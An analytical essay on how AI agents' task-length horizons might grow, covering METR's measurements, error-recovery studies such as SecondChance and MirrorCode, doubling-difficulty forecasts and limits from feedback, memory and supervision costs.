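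The same post shows how a modest change in slope can make progress look explosive. Its author proposed measuring a model by the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's human workers, the point where the two curves cross. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max crossed the human curve at 440 minutes. Opus 4.5, whose curve was almost parallel to the human one, crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The author warned against taking this number seriously. If people could do half of METR's 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% the human curve gives, the crossing for Opus 4.5 would fall to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

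Opus 4.5's flat slope may not have much to do with long tasks. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made all of its fitted curves slightly too shallow. METR's curve is also very sensitive to stray failures on easy tasks. METR demonstrated this with the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, by counting every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons dropped from about ten to about four. Failures on a few easy tasks had flattened the curve, which is nearly the opposite of what Lifland had in mind.

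METR also tested how well different curves predicted held-out results, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and fitting each curve to the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model was the most accurate. Giving each model its own slope added more noise than information. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual one. So METR's data give little reason to think that models differ in how fast their success rate falls as tasks get longer, and no good way to detect a gradual improvement if there is one.

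A sudden improvement in recovery would bend the trend in horizons upwards, but the trend so far is little evidence for or against such a rise. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of growth to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the best models would reach a 50% horizon of one month in about September 2028. With accelerating growth, they would reach it in about November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date, and the data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start.

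### Recovery measured directly

*When to Intervene?* comes closest to measuring r directly across model generations. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, on the same desktop computer tasks. Two language models labelled the errors in each run, and researchers checked every label. The older model recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer one from 65.9%. On tasks where both models and a third, Kimi K2.5, made errors, the rates were 43.8% and 64.4%.

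Dividing the errors by the number of runs shows that the newer model also made far fewer of them:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per run | 1.93 | 1.01 |
| Share of errors repaired | 45.6% | 65.9% |
| Unrepaired errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The newer model left a third as many errors unrepaired as the older one. In proportional terms, roughly three-fifths of that improvement came from making fewer errors and two-fifths from repairing a larger share of them. If every unrepaired error were fatal, the recovery formula would give the newer model a horizon about three times as long. But agents in the study completed 20.6% of tasks without repairing any of their errors, so a fair number of the errors were harmless.

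This rise in r is substantial but does not bring repair close to perfect. Two models are too few to show the shape of a trend. If the unrepaired share kept shrinking by the same proportion every seven months, r would reach 90% about a year and a half after Sonnet 4.5. If r instead kept rising by 20 percentage points every seven months, it would reach 100% within about a year. Testing a third generation on the same tasks would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study does not include one. Kimi K2.5, at 60.9%, does not count as one because it comes from another developer.

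Each model in this comparison was repairing its own errors, which may differ in difficulty. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* suggested that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to repair. If so, the rise in the share of errors repaired, from 45.6% to 65.9%, understates how much better the newer model was at repair. The rise also conflicts with that paper's findings, since here the stronger model repaired the larger share. The newer model's typical recovery still took as many steps as the older one's.

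*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gave every model the same errors to recover from, so that differences in the errors would not affect the comparison. The researchers collected mistakes that ten openly available models had made in customer-service, function-calling and everyday app tasks, and saved the state of the environment just after each mistake. Twelve models then continued from 129 of these saved points, either with no help or with a notice that something had gone wrong, the location of the mistake, or a repair plan. Before these runs, the researchers also checked whether each mistake could be fixed. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 were beyond repair, and could not tell for the remaining 57.

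The best model on SecondChance, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a repair plan. These figures are far below the 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the tests differ too much to show that recovery got worse. SecondChance includes only mistakes that still needed some repair when a model took over, so it excludes any that the original agent fixed straight away. Its errors also tend to look like successes. For instance, switching on roaming for the wrong phone line returns a confirmation message.

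SecondChance also has a much stricter standard for success. In the customer-service tasks, an agent has to correct the error, leave everything else intact, finish the task, follow the company's policy, tell the user what happened and make no false claims. A combined score like this can jump as if the agent had crossed a threshold, even when each underlying skill improves steadily. If an agent has to meet five independent requirements and meets each 60% of the time, it will meet all five 8% of the time. At 90% each, that rises to 59%, and at 97% each, to 86%.

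Task completion seems to behave in the same way. In *When to Intervene?*, agents that repaired all of their errors completed 60.0% of tasks, compared with 18.0% for those that repaired only some and 20.6% for those that repaired none. Runs with partial repair contain at least two errors, so their tasks may also have been harder. Even so, an agent that makes five errors will repair all of them about 2% of the time at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, 12% at Sonnet 4.5's and 59% if it repairs 90% of its errors. If the repair rate rises gradually, users would see most of the gain on long tasks late in that rise.

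The models in SecondChance sometimes fail to recover even when they know they have made a mistake. In the function-calling tasks with a known fix, telling a model that it had made a mistake, or where the mistake was, made almost no difference. Giving it a repair plan raised the number of runs that corrected the error from 10 to 70 out of 228, but only 37 of those 70 were complete recoveries. Among the openly available models, 10 of the 57 runs that fixed the error with a plan later undid the fix.

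Dokme and colleagues tested models from a single period, so their results don't yet show how quickly recovery is improving. Anyone could measure this by resuming future models from the same 129 points and counting how many more mistakes they repair. Every model failed to repair the same 12 of the 57 mistakes with a demonstrated fix, even with a repair plan.

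## Whether reliable recovery would make task length unbounded

A future model that could repair nearly all of its mistakes, including the 12 in SecondChance that no model fixed, could finish much longer tasks, but not tasks of any length. The length it could complete grows with 1 / (1 − r), where r is the share of errors it repairs, and stays finite as long as some errors go unrepaired. Forecasters who expect task length to shoot upwards therefore rely on other arguments, about what it would mean for an AI to surpass people and what long projects consist of.

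### The infinite-horizon argument

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to do every task expert humans can, with at least an 80% success rate at any task length, would have an infinite 80% time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if somebody builds such a system, horizons must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then. METR adds that an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI could do jobs of any length that people can do, not that it was arbitrarily capable.

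Lifland's version, in his AXRP interview, defines its terms more strictly. An AI succeeds at a task only if it works at least as efficiently as a person would. The length of a task is the time a typical specialist needs, assuming the specialist always finishes eventually, if only by trying every possible strategy. This avoids a quirk of METR's method, which times only the people who succeed. In an example from his interviewer, Daniel Filan, one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of job in an hour, and an AI can do 30% of such jobs. Under METR's method, the AI's 50% horizon is below an hour, although it is far better at these jobs than people are.

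METR's way of measuring task length matters more as tasks get longer. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which other mathematicians had failed to prove for more than three centuries. By METR's method, that makes it a seven-year task. An AI that solved half of all problems like it would have a 50% horizon of seven years and would probably be a better mathematician than anyone alive. So an AI might surpass people at everything and still have a finite horizon, depending on how METR or others define the length of such tasks.

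A more basic objection is that the argument assumes what it sets out to show. It starts from the belief that somebody will build an AI that does everything people can do. If horizons only ever grew exponentially, the same reasoning would show that nobody will. Lifland holds that belief on other grounds, and many people share it, but it implies only that growth speeds up sometime before such a system exists. The argument doesn't establish when or why this happens, and error recovery plays no part in it. It can even push a forecast back. Someone who expected AI to overtake programmers when horizons reached one month, and then decides that this takes an infinite horizon, would now forecast a later date because horizons have further to grow.

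### Errors that nobody can repair

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a godlike AI would be a finite system, so its horizon might grow from ten years to 10,000 but would always be finite. The project agreed that exponential growth is much more common than superexponential growth, but argued that METR's trend is a special case.

If unrecovered errors arrive at any constant rate, however low, the success rate approaches zero as tasks lengthen, which strengthens the objection. For the horizon to be infinite, the rate of unrecovered errors, or hazard rate, must fall quickly as the work goes on. If it falls by the same proportion each time the completed length doubles, that proportion must be more than half. At exactly half, each doubling adds as much risk as the one before, so the total risk still grows without limit.

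Hamilton estimates that the chance of failing in the next minute drops by well under half with each doubling of the time spent on a task, for both agents and people. On a Weibull curve the drop is always less than half, whatever its k, and on METR's logistic curve it only approaches half on very long tasks. Both curves therefore rule out an infinite horizon before anyone fits them to data, so they can't be evidence against one, and extending them can't support one.

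The best reply is that people make irreparable mistakes too. A person who ruins a piece of work starts again, and the lost time counts toward how long the task takes. An agent 100 times as fast could make 100 attempts in the time a person takes to make one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded.

Speed alone helps less than that suggests, because the chance that a single attempt succeeds shrinks as the task gets longer. Under a constant hazard, 100 attempts lengthen the 50% horizon about sevenfold, and 1,000 attempts lengthen it about tenfold. Retrying also requires a way to identify the attempt that worked, and the failed attempts must do no harm. Restarting from a recent saved copy works much better than restarting from scratch. If regular checks catch every error, the agent can complete tasks of any length. The disagreement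 is therefore about whether long tasks allow checks that reliable, and whether the damage can always be undone.

### Whether later doublings get easier

The infinite-horizon argument is about the end point. Another argument, about how horizons grow on the way there, is that long tasks resemble one another more than short tasks do. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that going from a horizon of one second to one day should take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, though both are increases of roughly 100,000-fold. Lifland makes the same point by comparing minutes with centuries.

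The project's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time: programming the site, raising money, hiring people. He needed ordinary skills and the general ability to learn new ones, combine them and work out which to use next, but no special skill for twenty-year projects. The project also notes that human ability mostly doesn't depend on how long a task is. For example, a programmer can usually write both short and long programs, or neither.

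Critics answer that METR's measure of task length mixes the number of steps with their difficulty. Its original suite ranges from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script to an eight-hour job that involves rewriting parts of a trading tool to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip. The second task has many more steps, and the steps are also much harder. But a task can be longer without having harder steps. Writing a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) takes much longer for a language with 200 features than for one with 20, though most of the added features are no harder than the first 20. If agents fail on long tasks because the steps are hard, an agent more skilled than people might be able to complete tasks of any length. If they fail because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake they can't fix, more skill helps only by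 making such mistakes rarer.

Lifland would answer that planning and error correction are skills, and that improving them helps at every step. That is true, but a steady fall in unrecovered errors only makes the length of task an agent can complete double at a steady pace. For later doublings to be easier, the last errors would have to be the easiest to remove, but they are more likely to be the ones that leave no trace or can't be undone.

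The data do not show doublings getting steadily easier. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises at close to a constant rate with each doubling of human time, except between two and 30 minutes, in the middle of the measured range, where it hardly rises. These results are weak evidence about tasks lasting months or years, where the argument should matter most.

### One parameter and what it does to a forecast

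The AI Futures Project expresses its view as a parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. Each doubling of the time horizon is d times as difficult as the one before. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1, and slower than exponential if d is above 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and d is 0.9, so that each later one is 10% shorter. The total time for all the doublings is

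4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of them. Small changes in d move that date a long way:

| d | Time for ten doublings | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 26 months | 40 months |
| 0.92 | 28 months | 50 months |
| 0.95 | 32 months | 80 months |
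| 0.99 | 38 months | 400 months |
| 1 | 40 months | never |

Ten doublings would lengthen a 16-hour horizon to about eight working years. In every row, the horizon reaches that length within 18 to 40 months, but the rows differ on when it becomes infinite, from under two years to never.

Early measurements would not show which row is right. After one year, the horizon would have grown about tenfold at d = 0.9 and eightfold at d = 1, a difference too small to detect because METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. After two years, it would have grown about 415-fold and 64-fold, which METR could tell apart if it had tasks long enough to measure either.

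The sum does not depend on the current horizon, so an agent with a horizon of 15 minutes and one with a horizon of 15 seconds would both reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. The calculation makes sense only if the doubling time depends on the horizon an agent has already reached, so that the weaker agent would start with slower doublings.

Measuring the doublings in months is a simplification. In the AI Futures Model, each doubling requires an increase in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train the leading AI, adjusted upwards as algorithms and data become more efficient. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a four-month first doubling would require a third of an order of magnitude, and an infinite horizon would require about 3.3 orders of magnitude. If it grew tenfold every two years, the same doublings would take 80 months instead of 40. Lifland expects spending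 on chips and the hiring of researchers to slow within a few years unless AI has automated a good deal of work by then. Automated AI research would speed up the growth of effective compute.

He set d mostly by intuition. He wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in horizon would be relative to one another, without knowing what value of d his answers implied, and then fitted the model's simple function to them as well as he could. He also gave some weight to how well the model reproduced past data, but was uneasy about that because he would expect superexponential growth eventually whatever the past looked like. The model's default for d is 0.92.

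The forecasts depend heavily on this choice. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by METR, reports that changing d could move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The note describes the 33-parameter model as "extremely sensitive" to d and offers an eight-parameter alternative. The researcher who wrote for METR about misreadings gives almost the same range of dates and says there is little data on how superexponential growth will be.

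The forecasters' own revisions, even combined, are smaller than the two decades that come from varying d. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the project's timelines slightly again.

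Even without d, an error in the growth rate matters far more than an error in today's horizon. METR's paper calculates this for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. On the trend at the time, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

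### Chaining short tasks into long ones

Even if no single agent could work for a year without a fatal error, a team of agents might complete a year's work in pieces. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, considered this in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, February 2026). Nobody can usefully divide up a one-hour debugging job, because every action depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work is a little easier to divide. People can split a month-long project, and they nearly always split projects that take years. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

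If every large project could be fully divided into shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some would act as managers and assign the tasks, others would do them, and all would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project rely on a sense of the bigger picture that their task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without it might take two months. She still thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people do.

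The word "consistently" matters here. A working year of 2,000 hours contains 25 tasks of 80 hours. An agent with a 50% horizon of 80 hours would complete all 25 about three times in 100 million. To complete all 25 half the time, it would need to succeed on each task about 97% of the time.

If a verifier at the end of each piece caught every failure, and a failed piece could be done again, the same 50% agent would always finish the year, averaging two attempts per piece. If the verifier wrongly passed one failed attempt in ten, about one accepted piece in 11 would be bad, and all 25 would be sound only 9% of the time. If it wrongly passed one in 100, all 25 would be sound 78% of the time. Chaining is then limited by the verifier's reliability rather than the agent's. It also depends on the task being divided correctly and the finished pieces fitting together.

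Success on week-long test tasks is weaker evidence about year-long work for agents than it is for people. Companies hire someone for years based on a week's trial because people who do well for a week tend to do well for longer. Agents can already pass many work trials for jobs they cannot do.

### Test tasks and real jobs

Some of that difference comes from the tests. The METR researcher points out that every task in METR's suite is self-contained, with no one to consult, while most months-long work involves other people. It would therefore be unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or only one who works entirely alone. Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between fields. METR's method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen than for software. Claude Sonnet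 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

METR tried to measure how much its tasks differ from ordinary work by scoring them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear success criteria or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. Extending this trend in a straight line from the average score to 9 would lower an agent's success rate by about 47 percentage points, though the data included no tasks that messy.

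A fair reply is that messiness lowers success rates without slowing their improvement. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier half. If that holds for longer and messier work, performance on real jobs will follow the test results after a delay. METR's data can't show whether it does, because the suite contains nothing as messy as a research paper.

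### Work that a program can check

If reliable recovery lifts the limit on task length, the first signs should appear where mistakes are easiest to find. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results in April in *MirrorCode* as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take people weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest of the 25 programs would take a human engineer weeks to months without AI.

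According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, the agent can run the original program on any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can call a tool that scores its code on those tests without ending the session. It has no internet access. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them. The task counts as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's exactly on every test. On the public leaderboard, each attempt may use up to seven days and ten billion tokens.

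Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* includes agents that worked far longer than any METR horizon. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that this would take an engineer two to 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. On one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

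The gotree rebuild failed under the benchmark's rule because even the best versions missed one of 2,001 tests, a rare case in a command for editing date annotations. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports overall solve rates at launch of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. No model solved any of the largest programs, although failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

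A rule that strict can make solve rates jump after a small gain, as with the combined scores in SecondChance. An agent with an independent 99.95% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests would pass them all 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it would do so 82% of the time.

The target programs are also open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI points out that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to have memorized, but it can't rule out that memory helped. A model that remembers how a program works makes fewer mistakes, so it has less to recover from.

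Cotra gave a similar picture in Planned Obsolescence in February, two months before the first MirrorCode results. She cited agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a huge game to another system, and judged that horizons on such extremely well-specified software tasks already seemed to exceed 100 hours. On its own suite of less precisely specified tasks, METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks in that suite that METR thought would take people over eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra guessed that horizons on tasks like METR's would also exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, up from her median guess of 24 hours a month earlier.

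### Where the recovery comes from

In MirrorCode, much of the help with recovery comes from outside the agent. The scoring tool reports mismatches on the visible tests, so the agent can learn of a mistake without suspecting one. It still has to find and fix the fault in its code, and a model that couldn't do that would make no real progress in 14 hours. To catch mistakes that the visible tests miss, the agent has to think of an input to try, and can then run the original program on it to get the right answer.

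Two of the tasks that METR's agents found hardest for their length involved working out a hidden function from its outputs, as in MirrorCode. Probing the function was difficult in those tasks, but it takes almost no effort in MirrorCode. The METR agents were 2025 models or older, so newer ones might do better, but the ease of getting feedback is the obvious difference between the two cases. METR found that without an easy way to check, such as unit tests, all of its agents often had trouble telling whether their solution was correct.

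Recovery from visible failures improved early. METR's staff sorted 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an o1 agent. Over a third of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the 32 o1 failures. Half of the o1 failures came from giving up too soon, a category that includes submitting an answer without checking it. This difference could be because o1 failed on harder tasks, as METR acknowledges. Still, the failures that became less common were those in which the environment had already reported the error.

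*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that whether self-correction helps depends on where the feedback comes from and how developers trained the model. It recommends that evaluations separate the feedback a model got in training from the information it has while working. For MirrorCode, this would mean running the same programs with the scoring tool switched off, and again without access to the original program. If solve rates hardly fell, the agents would be recovering through their own judgement, and the long runs would be a good guide to how they perform on work without tests. If solve rates fell sharply, the long runs would show how far an agent can go when a verifier finds its errors. METR's November results, in which models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, make a large fall more likely.

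Either way, the long MirrorCode runs support the argument about long tasks only where an accurate verifier exists and is easy to run. In those cases, an agent can complete work that would take a human weeks, and better error recovery should let it complete even longer tasks. Training can also use such verifiers, since software can score millions of attempts. For work without one, the same models may have much shorter horizons, and the benchmark gives no evidence that those horizons will jump when coding horizons do.

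### What still limits an agent that repairs its mistakes

An agent can correct an error only after learning of it, which takes a long time in many jobs. Suppose the hospital group asks an agent to design the discharge policy rather than analyse it. The agent has to wait a month after each change to see how many patients came back, so however high r is, it could correct the policy at most 12 times a year. A simulation of the hospital might give faster feedback, but the results would then depend on the simulation being accurate.

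Slow feedback also limits training. In explaining why AI lags behind people on long work, the AI Futures Project noted that a company can't make an AI practise founding a firm or running a political campaign a billion times. Even playing a ten-hour video game a billion times would take ten billion hours. Neural networks have so far needed many more examples than people do. Unless that changes, developers will find it hardest to train recovery on the tasks where mistakes take longest to show.

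Other mistakes go unnoticed because the task doesn't define clearly enough what would count as one. In one METR task, an agent had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. GPT-4o looked for the tallest building completed in 1972. Its code ran without an error and returned a building, so no tool output could have revealed the mistake. A later model, o1-preview, read the question correctly. Long projects involve many such choices of interpretation, and often the person who set the task doesn't know which reading they want until they see a result. METR's agents also tended to guess rather than ask. Given a document describing how to use an interface, they typically opened it only after an error.

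Memory also limits task length. A model can read only so much text at a time, so on long jobs the software around it replaces older parts of the record with a summary, as it does for MirrorCode agents. Each summary may drop something that matters later. If a fact has a 99% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 of them, just as small error rates compound over many steps. Writing the fact to a file protects it if the agent remembers to look there. In 2025 the AI Futures Project recommended watching Claude play Pokémon to see the effects of poor memory. The model often seemed to forget where it was, repeated things it had already done, and spent hours in areas that a person would finish in minutes.

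An agent that kept its whole record and reread it at every step would not lose facts through summarizing, but a task ten times as long would then require it to process about 100 times as much text. Summaries reduce the amount of text but leave out some facts.

For now, cost is not the main limit on checkable work. METR found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would at $143.61 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take a person two to 17 weeks, which would cost about $11,500 to $98,000 at that wage. The agent's run cost at most about 2% of that. But Lifland's definition of the horizon includes efficiency, so an agent that could repair any error but needed endless rework would not have an infinite horizon.

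The cost of supervision may fall more slowly than the cost of the agent's own work. The METR researcher warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take a person longer. If each intervention takes twice as long, the supervisor saves no time.
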